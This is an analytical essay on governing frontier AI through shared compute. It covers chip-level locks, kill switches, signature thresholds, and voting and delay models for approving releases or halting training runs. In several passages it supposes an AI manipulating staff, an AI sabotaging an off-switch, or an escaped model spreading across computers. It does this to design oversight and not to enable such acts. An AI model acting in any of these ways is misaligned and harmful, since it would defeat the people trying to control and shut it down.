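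Locking every chip would also stop ordinary AI services, and a member could use that threat to extract concessions. The threat would be worse from a member that had secretly disabled the lock on its own chips, since its refusal would stop only everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie therefore let some fraction of the approvers extend the old ruleset. With five approvers, the number of signatures an extension needs determines who can force a stop:

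| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Refusals needed to stop the chips at expiry | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | One member can hold the others to ransom |
| 3 | 3 | Three members can do so together |
| 1 | 5 | One member can secretly prolong the old rules for itself |

If three signatures are enough for an extension, a single worried member can no longer force a stop. It also can't get a stricter ruleset, because that needs all five signatures and the least worried member can refuse.

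The secret extension in the last row could happen after all five members had signed a stricter ruleset. One member could then sign an extension of the old rules and use it in a hidden data centre, where the chips could not detect that a newer ruleset existed. Chips can prove remotely which version they are running, but a government could claim that any missing chips were lost in transit.

Aarne and Petrie also discuss a less drastic fallback, the baseline ruleset. When the current rules expire, the chips would revert to a permanent, stricter set that allows only small clusters and uses the authorities have already approved, such as running a model they consider safe. Deadlock would then stop frontier training while hospitals and businesses kept their AI services. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights, because no later vote could take these uses away.

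If the baseline permits a model that later turns out to be dangerous, the members can't reliably withdraw permission. They also can't force operators to fix a bug in the baseline itself. Aarne and Petrie consider it too difficult for early versions of the technology.

A lock can also slow the response to cheating. Members can all abandon an agreement that relies only on monitoring as soon as one of them cheats. But if their chips enforce the rules, a member that gets around the lock escapes the rules while the others are still bound, and if that member has a veto, it can block the update that would release the others.

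Aarne and Petrie calculate when a state would benefit from cheating in a two-state contest. They assign a value of 1 to continued cooperation, 1.5 to winning an AI race, and 0 to both defeat and catastrophe. If an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the cheater has a probability p of winning if there is no catastrophe, the expected value of cheating is 1.5 × 0.9 × p. This exceeds the value of cooperation when p is above about 0.74.

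They think p would probably be higher under locked chips, so they expect an agreement based on monitoring to be more stable. The result depends heavily on the assumed values. If winning is worth 2, for example, cheating is worthwhile when p is above about 0.56. The model also assumes that defeat by a rival is no better than catastrophe, which probably understates the temptation to cheat.

### Kill switches

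If any one founder could use the kill switches alone, each could halt the data centres without a vote or waiting for a licence to expire. Forethought wants the switches mainly in case the US takes full control of the data centres after building AGI. They are also most likely to fail in that situation, because the US could cut the connection between a foreign leader's switch and a data centre on US soil.

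A dead man's switch, which stops the machines unless someone keeps renewing permission, is harder to defeat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design that spreads thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block shuts down an essential circuit when its licence expires. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100 chip's area. Under another scheme, a chip whose licence expired would drop to 1% of its normal performance.

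Remote switches can also conflict with security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a plan for a project run by the US government, recommends disconnecting the data centres from outside networks. This rules out a remote shutdown device, so even the President would have to give the order through a designated person inside the project.

That plan would let any technical employee halt a training run through the same designated person. This person would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and the board and a senior official might review it a few hours later. Longer pauses would need more senior approval. Toyota uses a similar system in its factories, where any worker on the production line can pull a cable to stop it.

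A consortium could adapt this by letting one founder stop a run for a day, three for a week, and six for longer. A false alarm by one founder would waste a day of computing. The number of false alarms would depend on how many members held a switch and how good their judgement was.

Time limits give less protection against coercion. A member could threaten repeated one-day halts unless it got better terms, so the consortium would also need to limit how often each member could use the switch. Ansari considers politics the main obstacle to remote disablement, because many states would not let a single authority switch off their chips. Requiring several countries to agree would reduce any single authority's power, but would also bring back the delay that a kill switch is meant to avoid.

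Sabotage is a further risk. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open questions how to prevent hackers, or an AI system with harmful goals, from triggering an international off-switch. If nine governments each had a working switch, a saboteur would need to break into only the least secure one. To unlock a model protected by a six-of-nine key, the saboteur would have to steal six shares.

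Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some risk of sabotage by staff because a dangerous model might cause harm before anyone could review a request to pause, and expects that requiring senior approval after an hour would limit the damage. Petrie and colleagues guard against a more destructive kind of sabotage, in which someone remotely triggers a mechanism that permanently disables the chips. Their chips could have such a mechanism to respond if someone opened the case, but it would be separate from the guarantee processor to prevent remote triggering.

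### What exists in 2026

Secret sharing is established cryptography, and consumer devices already check the manufacturer's signature before installing new firmware. The chip-based locks are much less advanced. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and gave the lowest rating to a system that lets a training run start only after several parties have signed.

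| Component | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware and proof of a chip's identity | On sale in Nvidia's H100 | Ansari |
| Tests that keep both the model and the questions secret | Prototype | Petrie and colleagues |
| Splitting a model between members | Experiments on small networks in 2018 | Martic and colleagues |
| Guarantee processors and off-switches in chips | Designs that still need research and development | Ansari |
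| Baseline ruleset | Proposal | Aarne and Petrie |
| Training runs that need several governments' signatures | Concept with no prototype | Ansari |

No one has settled who would hold the signing keys for such a training run, or what would happen if a signatory didn't respond. Unless the rules set a deadline, a missing response would hold up the run just as a veto would.

The H100's security features were also designed for other purposes. Its counters track how much computing it does, but they are meant for finding faults, and a determined owner could easily manipulate them. In 2025 Petrie and colleagues reported that the protections for confidential work on such chips did not yet cover jobs spread across several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would cover them. A year later Ansari still listed this as the central limitation, since frontier training uses hundreds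 or thousands of chips at once.

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the missing hardware and another four years to get it into wide enough use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that even then, older chips would keep running for years with few or no such controls.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million. The first part, which could be ready in one to three years, would adapt seals, locks and cameras for existing data centres. These would show the other members that someone had tampered with the machines, but they would not stop a government that no longer cared about being caught.

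## Models of error: when one member can act and when all must agree

A key or a chip can require one, three or all five signatures, so the members still have to choose the number. Even members who want the same outcome will sometimes misread a test, and the number of signatures determines how many of them must be wrong before the group makes a mistake.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose any of twenty countries could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. Nineteen conclude that this would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and sprays them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to describe what it calls the unilateralist's curse, in which any member of a group can act alone, so the member with the most optimistic judgement decides for everyone.

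This can happen even if every member is acting for the common good and none is biased. In their model, N members each estimate a project's value to the world. An estimate is the true value V plus a random error, and a member goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, a harmful project goes ahead with probability

P = 1 − F(−V)<sup>N</sup>

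Here F(−V) is the chance that one member correctly holds back, and all N must do so to prevent the project. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the project is worth −1, a member deciding alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With four members who can each act alone, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. The highest estimate gets further from the truth as the group grows, even though the average of many estimates tends to be accurate.

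It also takes only one party to publish a secret. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Then staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced together the mechanism and published it, because they believed that secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publishing it was a mistake. In a consortium, any member with a readable copy of the weights could likewise publish them.

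"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity", under which members act alone less often, by just enough to cancel the curse. Members can start by sharing their evidence, although this may not end the disagreement and can itself be risky. For example, a member that explains exactly how a model breaks into a network also teaches the others how to do it.

Members can also correct for the curse without talking. Each member estimates what the project would be worth if that member's estimate were the highest in the group, much as a careful bidder at an auction bids less than its own estimate. Under the model's assumptions, each of four members should then act only on an estimate above 1, rather than 0. That cuts the chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead from 50% to about 9%, while a project worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. But governments can't quantify their estimates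 this precisely, so Bostrom and colleagues doubt that the method is practical.

A simpler solution is for members to keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. Even letting the tallest member decide would work fairly well, because only one person's errors would matter. In the five-member case, this rule would cut the chance of the harmful project from 58% to 16%, and a majority vote would cut it to 3%. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether a country that intends to go ahead whatever the result should get a vote, since it would influence the others without giving up any freedom itself. A consortium would face the same question about a member that is preparing to leave.

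History gives some reason to doubt the principle. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved of what they were doing. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. One reply is that people remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. Another is that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse was a useful correction.

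The blog post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that a further norm against acting alone would slow progress in most fields, because conformity, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back. It also argues that even for weapons technology, the dangers are widely understood and well-meaning people acting alone are a minor problem. This is less convincing for frontier AI, because OpenAI took 25 days in 2026 to settle whether its own model had critical cyber capabilities.

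Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI belongs to all three. His drug example also suggests treating training and release differently, because members can approve a doubtful training run and stop it later, but no later stage catches a mistaken release of weights.

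### One approval or five

Requiring everyone's consent prevents the most optimistic member from deciding, but it lets the most pessimistic one decide instead. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling" and point out that it is the same problem in reverse. If any member can block a project, too few good projects go ahead.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared organisations built on these two principles. In a "polyarchy", any one evaluator can approve a project, even if another rejects it. In a "hierarchy", a project needs approval at every level. If two evaluators each independently approve a project with probability p, it goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − p)² in the polyarchy and p² in the hierarchy. The formulas apply to good and bad projects alike, so the polyarchy accepts more of both than the hierarchy does.

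In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extended the comparison to committees and asked how much consensus a committee should require. Their answer depends on the cost of each kind of error and the cost of evaluating projects.

The five members from the earlier example can show how much the number matters. Assume that they judge independently and that each one:

- wrongly approves a dangerous release with probability 0.1
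- wrongly rejects a safe release with probability 0.1
- recognises a real danger during training with probability 0.7
- raises a false alarm about a harmless run with probability 0.05

| Members who must agree | Dangerous release goes out | Safe release blocked | Real danger leads to a halt | Harmless run stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% | 99.8% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% | 96.9% | 2.3% |
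| 3 (majority) | 0.86% | 0.86% | 83.7% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% | 52.8% | 0.003% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.001% | 41% | 16.8% | under 0.001% |

The first column shows how many members must approve a release, or must vote to halt a run that would otherwise continue. Unanimity is therefore the safest rule for releasing a model and the most dangerous for stopping a run. A consortium that applied the same strict threshold to every decision would almost never release a dangerous model, but it would fail to halt five out of six dangerous runs.

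### How many should agree to start, and how many to stop

The safest rule isn't necessarily the best one, because blocking a safe model means losing its benefits. Suppose half of all proposed releases are dangerous. Requiring four approvals instead of three is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than nine times as much harm as a safe one does good. Requiring all five instead of four is worthwhile only if the harm is more than 729 times the good. If just one proposal in ten is dangerous, those figures rise to 81 and 6,561. The harm from a model that could help someone kill millions of people might well exceed these thresholds, especially if the release can't be undone, but the harm from an ordinary chatbot upgrade would not.

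For halts, the comparison that matters is between letting one member act alone and requiring two to agree. Requiring a second member's agreement cuts false alarms by a factor of ten and still stops 97% of dangerous runs. Over ten checks on a harmless run, the chance of at least one needless stop is 92% if one member can halt alone and 20% if two must agree (assuming that errors at one check don't affect the next). If one check in a hundred involves a real danger, letting one member halt alone is better only if missing a danger does more than about 700 times as much harm as a needless stop. That seems likely if a stop lasts a day, but less so if it lasts for months and a rival outside the consortium keeps training.

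How strongly an alarm indicates danger depends on whether the other members have examined the evidence. Suppose a danger is 1% likely before anyone checks. After one member raises an alarm, it is about 12% likely. If the other four members examine the run independently and see nothing wrong, the probability falls to about 0.14%, below the original 1%. If one of them agrees with the alarm and three don't, it is about 6%. These figures favour letting any member stop a run briefly so that the others can examine it, and requiring the agreement of at least one more member to prolong the halt.

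Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, reached a similar asymmetry by a different argument. He also wrote about cooling the planet, which is so cheap that the country wanting the most cooling could impose that amount on everyone. In his model, countries want different amounts, and too much is worse than too little. He proposed requiring a supermajority to increase the amount while letting a minority reduce it, and showed that this rule produces the best result for the group under strong simplifying assumptions.

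Suppose five members want different limits on training compute, and each loses three times as much from a limit one step too high as from one a step too low. If four want to raise the limit, they gain one unit each and the fifth loses three, so the group benefits. If only three want to raise it, they gain three units in total and the other two lose six. An increase should therefore need four votes and a reduction only two.

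If starting a run takes four votes and stopping it takes two, the same two cautious members can block the run before it begins or stop it afterward.

### The price of agreement

Even members with perfect judgment would need time and effort to reach agreement. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weighed that time and effort against the harm of being outvoted.

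Buchanan and Tullock start with a person who is choosing a voting rule without knowing which future votes will go against them. Like Posner and Sykes, they expect "decision-making costs" to rise as more people must agree, and "external costs", the harm from being outvoted, to fall. External costs are highest when anyone can act in the group's name and reach zero at unanimity. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

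Decision-making costs rise especially fast near unanimity because of bargaining. If a release needs four votes out of five and one member demands extra chips for its approval, the others can go ahead without it. If the release needs all five, they have to hand over the chips or abandon the release. No member's approval can then be replaced, so the most stubborn member can hold out for the largest share. Buchanan and Tullock count the agreements that never happen as part of these costs.

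Buchanan and Tullock conclude in the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* that a rational person would always want unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort. If that time and effort were the only concern, the most efficient rule would be dictatorship, according to *The Costs of Decision-Making*. Actual groups fall between these extremes and shouldn't use the same rule for everything. Buchanan and Tullock favour something close to unanimity when a decision could severely damage someone's existing rights, as when a landowner needs nearly all the neighbours to agree to a new use of a site. They accept a lower threshold for most ordinary government services. Releasing weights resembles the land-use decision, and scheduling routine tests resembles an ordinary service.

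The argument for unanimity assumes that refusing consent protects a person from harm, which is no longer true once a training run is under way. The harm a member can expect from other members' decisions therefore rises with the number of members who must agree to a halt. Unanimity also doesn't protect against an error that all five members make.

### When everyone relies on the same test

The calculations for the five members assume that each makes mistakes independently of the others. In practice, they might all read the same test report, hire the same auditor, or use the same AI system to look for flaws. If that shared source misses a danger, requiring all five members to approve gives no more protection than requiring one.

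Suppose that in half of all cases the five members rely on a shared test that is exactly as reliable as one member, and in the other half they judge independently:

| Result | One member is enough | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous release goes out | 25.5% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| Real danger leads to a halt | 84.9% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| Harmless run stopped | 13.8% | 2.6% | 2.5% |

When members rely on the same test, requiring unanimity for a release is hardly safer than requiring a majority. Even if they shared a test in only one case out of ten, a dangerous model would pass a unanimous vote about 1% of the time, a thousand times as often as with independent judgements. A second test that fails in different ways would help more than a stricter voting rule.

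Pressure on the members can have the same effect. *When Consensus Acquits* models courts whose judges may have been captured, for example by bribes or threats. A unanimous verdict then becomes suspicious, because honest judges who all see strong evidence look much like captured judges who all follow orders. The paper recommends acquitting when every judge votes to convict, as the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Jewish law, did. A consortium needn't go that far, but it could treat five quick approvals as a reason to ask how each member reached its view.

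A comment under *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* sums up the remedy as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Members would run separate tests and record their conclusions before discussing them. Discussing them first would help members catch simple misunderstandings but would also make their errors more alike.

### Voting against one's own evidence

The voting rule may also change how members vote. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that requiring a jury to be unanimous can make it more likely to convict an innocent person, and that this risk can grow with the size of the jury.

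A juror's vote affects the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts may reason that the others must have seen strong evidence and vote to convict as well. If several jurors think this way, each is relying on evidence that the others don't have.

In a consortium that requires unanimity for a release, a member that sees a warning sign could reason in the same way. If the other four approve because their own tests looked safe, the five results together favour safety by 729 to 1. When half of the proposed releases are dangerous and both kinds of error are equally bad, the member would rather approve. But if everyone always approved, the approvals would give no information about the test results, so in the model's equilibrium a member with a warning sign approves about half the time.

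The consortium then releases the dangerous model in 5% of cases, instead of 0.001%. Under majority voting it would do so in only 0.86%, because a member whose vote breaks a two-two tie has good reason to follow its own evidence. Unanimity still blocks 23% of safe releases, so in this case it is worse than majority voting on both types of error.

The result depends on the stakes. If a dangerous release does more than 729 times as much harm as a safe one does good, a member with a warning sign should refuse even if the other four have seen safe results. Unanimity then works as intended, which is another reason to reserve it for releases that could be catastrophic. Sharing test results before the vote would also help, since members would no longer have to guess what the others had seen. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports that laboratory subjects do vote strategically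 under unanimity, although the group decisions differed from the theory.

### Unequal stakes and the cost of holding back

So far the members have disagreed only about the facts, but members who agree on every test result can still want different approval rules if their stakes differ. Suppose half of proposed releases are dangerous. A country that hosts the project and gets most of the revenue might expect to lose five times as much from a dangerous release as it gains from a safe one. By the earlier calculation, it would prefer a majority rule. A partner that earns little might put the ratio at 50 and want four approvals, and one with weak cyber defences might put it at 1,000 and want unanimity.

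According to Forethought, Posner and Sykes expect groups of similar states to accept lower voting thresholds because their members have less to fear from each other. By that logic, nine close allies could accept majority rule more easily than the US and China could.

Governments can also have different stakes in halting frontier AI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers the errors several governments could make when deciding whether to sign a treaty to halt it. Wrongly continuing could kill everyone, while wrongly halting would deprive each country of economic, medical and military benefits and could leave it behind countries that don't sign or don't comply. A government that expects others to cheat may therefore vote against a halt even if it agrees with them about the danger.

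Withholding a model also protects people less if attackers can get something similar elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes for a model whose weights are withheld. If attackers would need six months on average and defenders eighteen, withholding gives the attackers an advantage. That alone doesn't justify release, because publishing the weights also helps opportunists who would never have found a substitute, and some harm is irreversible. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, and finds each best under some assumptions.

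Besides releasing a model to everyone or withholding it, members may be able to give defenders early access. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a developer that can do this while attackers remain one model generation behind. The calculation used 150 random draws of the uncertain inputs for each step from one model to the next. Early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, and the highest figure was for the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its more capable Mythos Preview. The result assumes that attackers can't get the model during the early-access period, so a single leak could remove the advantage.

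Early access would also make a lower approval threshold more reasonable for a consortium. If members keep the weights and can end access quickly, they could let a majority approve a trial with selected defenders and require four or five votes to publish the weights. The threshold for ending the trial would need to be low too.

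## Models of delay: what agreement costs in time, and when it saves time

Members can judge a danger correctly and still act too late. Getting each member's consent takes time, and a member that likes the existing rule may never agree to change it. But rivals bound by a common rule can sometimes switch the machines off sooner than they would if each decided separately.

### Why an old limit is hard to move

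A veto player is a person or group that must agree before a policy can change. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, uses the idea to compare governments, where a president, a second chamber of parliament or a coalition partner can be a veto player. He treats each player's preferred policy as a point on a map and assumes that the player accepts any policy closer to that point than the current policy is. Change is possible only where the players' acceptable areas all overlap. Adding a veto player can shrink this overlap or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it. The overlap also tends to shrink as the players' preferences move further apart.

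Suppose five members want training compute limited to 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 units, and the present limit is 6. A new test result alarms them all equally, and each now wants a limit two units lower than before, so their preferences become 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Four of the five want a stricter limit. The fifth is just as alarmed as the others but is content with 6, so under unanimity nothing changes. If four votes are enough, the members can agree on a limit between 4 and 6, because the member that wants 5 prefers anything in that range to the present limit. A simple majority would probably settle on 4, the middle member's preference.

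If the test had reassured them instead, their preferences would have risen to 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Unanimity would again have kept the limit at 6, this time because the most cautious member already preferred it. A sixth member with preferences between the others' would change neither result, but one with more extreme preferences would widen the range of limits that nobody can change. Under unanimity, then, whether a limit can move depends less on the number of members than on how far apart the two most extreme members are.

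Tsebelis doesn't assume that quick change is good. People who dislike the present policy will want a system that can change fast, and its supporters will want a stable one. He also says that "default solution" would be a better term than "status quo", since doing nothing may not preserve the old situation. For example, a limit on training can stay the same while the model under it becomes more capable.

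*The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf, 1988) compares West German federalism with the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, to explain how members get stuck with a rule. When governments first negotiate a joint policy, each remains free to go its own way if they fail to agree, so they join only if they expect to gain or get something in return. Once they are inside and can't easily leave, failure to agree keeps the existing policy in place. Under unanimity, one government that still prefers the policy can preserve it, even if circumstances have changed and most members want to abandon it.

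The trap arises when member governments take the central decisions themselves and must agree unanimously or nearly so. Scharpf thinks small groups of governments tend to end up deciding unanimously even when their rules don't require it, because a cautious government would rather give up some victories than risk losing an important vote.

His main European example is the Common Agricultural Policy, which guaranteed farmers high prices. They produced huge surpluses, which the Community paid to buy, store and dispose of. West Germany paid more into the budget than it got back, but it had insisted on high prices to protect its farmers and, like everyone else, had underestimated the cost. By the time it realized this, changing the policy required unanimous agreement. The members made some adjustments in 1984, when the Community was running out of money. Raising its revenue also required unanimity,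 which gave the two large net contributors, Britain and West Germany, leverage. A consortium could deliberately create similar opportunities to renegotiate by letting its budget or its training permits expire at regular intervals.

A joint system can also take away a member's power to act alone on matters the group hasn't settled. Scharpf observes that moving regulation to the European level had mostly frustrated governments that wanted stricter controls on pollution. A uniform rule could similarly frustrate a worried consortium member.

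Scharpf's cases concern subsidies and budgets over many years, so they are weak evidence of how governments behave in the first week of an emergency. He also accepts that members can escape the trap if they treat a decision as a common problem rather than a chance to bargain, which an obvious shared danger might encourage. Changing the voting rule after members have joined is a poor plan, however. Scharpf's later paper, *No exit from the joint decision trap?*, describes a high-powered German commission, set up in 2003, that failed to agree on constitutional reforms. A consortium that wants a fast emergency procedure should probably write it before anyone joins.

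### How long five consents take

Members can use Tsebelis's model to work out whether a change is possible, but not when it will happen. Suppose the five members see an alarming result at the same moment and will all eventually agree to stop the run. Each takes three days on average to decide, independently of the others. Suppose also that the waiting times are exponential, so a member still undecided is as likely to decide in the next hour as it was in the first.

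With five members undecided, the first consent arrives after 3/5 of a day on average. Four are then left, so the second takes another 3/4 of a day, and so on:

3/5 + 3/4 + 3/3 + 3/2 + 3/1 = 6.85 days

The last member accounts for three of those days. If the members consider the matter one after another, perhaps because each government wants to see what the previous one decided, the total is 5 × 3 = 15 days.

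What these delays cost depends on what is happening in the meantime. Suppose a model has escaped its operators' control and the number of computers it has broken into doubles every two days:

| Consents needed to stop | Average wait in days | Harm by then (1 at the alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.35 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3.85 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 6.85 | 10.7 |
| 5, in sequence | 15 | 181 |

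Even these figures understate the average harm, because a long delay adds more harm than a short one saves. The average is 2.6 with three consents and 5.4 with four. With five it has no upper bound, because the chance that the last member is still undecided halves only every 2.1 days, while the harm doubles every two days. In reality the harm would stop growing once there was nothing left to break into, but most of the average would still come from the rare cases in which one member long delayed the decision. The fifth consent takes more than ten days in about one case in six, and after ten days the harm has grown 32-fold.

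A deadline greatly limits the harm from delay. If the members treat two days' silence as consent to a halt, the harm can at most double before the machines stop. Waiting for a second member to confirm the alarm takes only about 0.75 days longer than letting one member act alone, and in the earlier error calculations it cut false alarms tenfold.

When the machines are off by default, the same delays leave chips idle. Starting a run takes about three times as long under unanimity as under majority rule, so it wastes about three times as much money if each idle day costs the same. This waste is a nuisance, but it doesn't compound unless a competitor outside the consortium is catching up.

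The three-day figure is only an illustration. If each member takes a week on average, getting all five consents takes 16 days on average, and the harm grows about 250-fold. The independence of members' decisions is also an assumption. Members who share evidence might all decide within hours, or they might all wait to see what the largest member does.

### When a slower decision is worth it

Delay is useful if members learn something in the meantime. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) models a group voting on a project it can't undo. The group can approve the project now or vote again one period later. Each member knows whether it would gain from the project today, but not whether it would gain in the next period. In one example, a country is deciding whether to adopt the euro, and its citizens gradually find out what the change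 would mean for them. Deciding whether to release weights is similar if members don't yet know how exposed their own networks are.

Suppose each member has an even chance of gaining from a project, and cheap and expensive projects are equally likely. If the group had to decide immediately, a simple majority would be the best rule. With a second vote available, the best threshold rises to between 63.6% and 66.7%. A higher threshold makes members more willing to approve a good project at once, since it might fail in the second vote. It also makes them more willing to wait on a bad one, since the others are less likely to force it through later.

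The option to wait can make a group worse off, though it never harms an individual deciding alone. Applied to five members, Messner and Polborn's formulas give four votes as the best rule when a second vote is possible, but the average payoff is still about 4% lower than under a single, final majority vote. In a single, final vote, a member that doesn't gain today would accept a project costing up to 25% of the benefit to a member that gains. With four votes needed and a second vote to come, it accepts only up to 19%. The group therefore postpones some projects that were worth starting, and may then reject them.

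The model assumes that members forgo one period of benefits while the group waits, but that nothing gets worse. That assumption fits holding back a set of weights reasonably well, but it fits leaving a dangerous run going poorly. The result therefore lends some support to Forethought's two-thirds rule for releases but none to a similar rule for halts.

In Messner and Polborn's model, the information arrives on a fixed date. *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2018) instead lets the group choose when to stop collecting evidence. At each date, members can vote for one of two options or for collecting more evidence, and the process ends when enough of them vote for the same option. Requiring more votes for a decision leads to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions.

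*Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?* (Chan and Suen, 2012), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, argues that under a simple majority rule, one very impatient member can rush the whole group. Suppose two members of a five-member panel lean towards releasing a model, two lean towards cancelling the release, and the fifth wants a decision today and will vote for whichever option currently looks better. The pair that favours release worries that one bad test tomorrow will give the other side its third vote, so it votes for release now, while the fifth member is still on its side. The pair that favours cancelling has the same reason to hurry. If the rule requires four votes, neither pair can win with the impatient member alone, so both have much less reason to rush.

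A very patient member, by contrast, can't stall a four-out-of-five vote by itself, though it can stall a unanimous one. Chan and Suen don't claim that supermajorities are always better, since supermajorities tend to produce too much deliberation and majorities too little. In the 2018 paper, committees with balanced views would unanimously prefer letting a moderate chairman control the deliberation to requiring unanimity. A consortium might similarly let a neutral official decide when testing has gone on long enough and call the vote.

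However, members can learn some things only by going ahead. Strulovici (2009), in *Learning While Voting*, modelled a group that repeatedly chooses between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that benefits only some members. A member can discover that it is a winner only while the group is pursuing the risky option, and members who get no good news grow more doubtful that they are winners. The group can switch back whenever a majority wants to.

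A single decision-maker would accept a poor expected payoff for a while in order to learn more, and would give up when the chance of being a winner fell to

p = μs / (μg + g − s)

Here s is the safe payoff, g is a winner's average payoff from the risky option, and μ is the decision-maker's discount rate divided by the rate at which good news reaches a winner. If s is 1, g is 2 and μ is 1, the decision-maker continues until the chance falls to one third. Someone who cared only about today's payoff would stop at one half. Groups stop earlier than the single decision-maker, and members of a very large group behave as though they had nothing to learn.

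They do so because they share control. A member may turn out to be a loser after the winners have gained a majority and can continue for good, which Strulovici calls the "loser trap". Or it may discover that it is a winner just before the others vote to stop ("winner frustration"). Requiring unanimity to continue removes the first risk but makes the second worse, and requiring unanimity to stop does the opposite.

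Strulovici's remedy is a threshold that rises over time on a schedule fixed at the start. For example, a consortium could require three votes for the first stage of a training run, four for the second and five for the last, so that the run continues only if more and more members find it worthwhile. *Collective experimentation*, a laboratory test of a simpler model of the same kind, gives some reason for caution, because simple majority did better than the rule that was best in theory. However, that rule prevented votes midway and was not a rising threshold.

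The case for patience is also weaker when a group learns through harmful surprises. Strulovici finds that such a group may stop too early or too late, depending on where it starts. In his model, switching back to the safe option also ends the risk, which would not be true for a group whose AI system had already escaped.

### When rivals wait for each other

Companies with separate models don't need anyone's consent to stop, but each may refuse to stop while the others continue. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a race between teams to build the first powerful AI, in which each team can improve its chances by skimping on safety. More teams and more enmity between them can raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also rises as the teams learn more about each other. For example, a team that knows it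 is slightly behind also knows that a small cut in safety might put it ahead.

Aarne and Petrie's payoffs for cheating on locked chips also help to show when an agreement would change what rivals do. The payoffs are 1 for cooperation, 1.5 for winning and 0 for defeat or catastrophe, with a 10% risk of catastrophe. If two equally good companies race, each has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.675. Now suppose one company stops while its rival carries on, and then has to rejoin the race from behind. If the head start gives the rival a 70% chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, the rival's expected payoff rises to 0.945, and that of the company that stopped falls to 0.405.

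| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A 1, B 1 | A 0.405, B 0.945 |
| **A continues** | A 0.945, B 0.405 | A 0.675, B 0.675 |

A does best to stop if B stops and to continue if B continues. Both would be better off if both stopped, but neither wants to go first, so they could both continue indefinitely while each sincerely says that it would stop if the other did.

A conditional commitment is a promise to stop if others stop. Two companies that make this promise to each other can both continue without breaking it, so something has to make them stop together, such as a date, a test score, or a third party that collects the promises and announces the halt. This matters more with five companies. Suppose two of them will stop if at least one other does, the third requires two others, the fourth requires three, and the fifth requires four. If each waits to see the others stop,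 none will stop. A third party holding all five promises can see that a general halt would satisfy them all and order it at once. If the fifth company drops out, the remaining four still satisfy each other's conditions.

Agreeing on a trigger beforehand also lets the companies negotiate before the dangerous model exists, when the talks can take months without doing damage. With the waiting times used earlier, five companies that start negotiating after the alarm and need unanimous consent take 6.85 days, and the harm grows more than tenfold. If they have already agreed to stop at a certain test score, and confirming the score takes a day, the harm grows by a factor of 1.4. However, the drafters have to guess which test will matter, and if the test misses a danger, the companies still have to negotiate after the alarm.

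All this depends on the size of the head start. If continuing alone gives an 80% chance of winning instead of 70%, the expected payoff of continuing rises to 1.08, and A would rather continue even when B has stopped. A promise to stop is then worth little unless breaking it carries a penalty, and on these numbers a penalty slightly above 0.08 would be enough. Quick inspection would also work, by catching the cheater before it gets far ahead.

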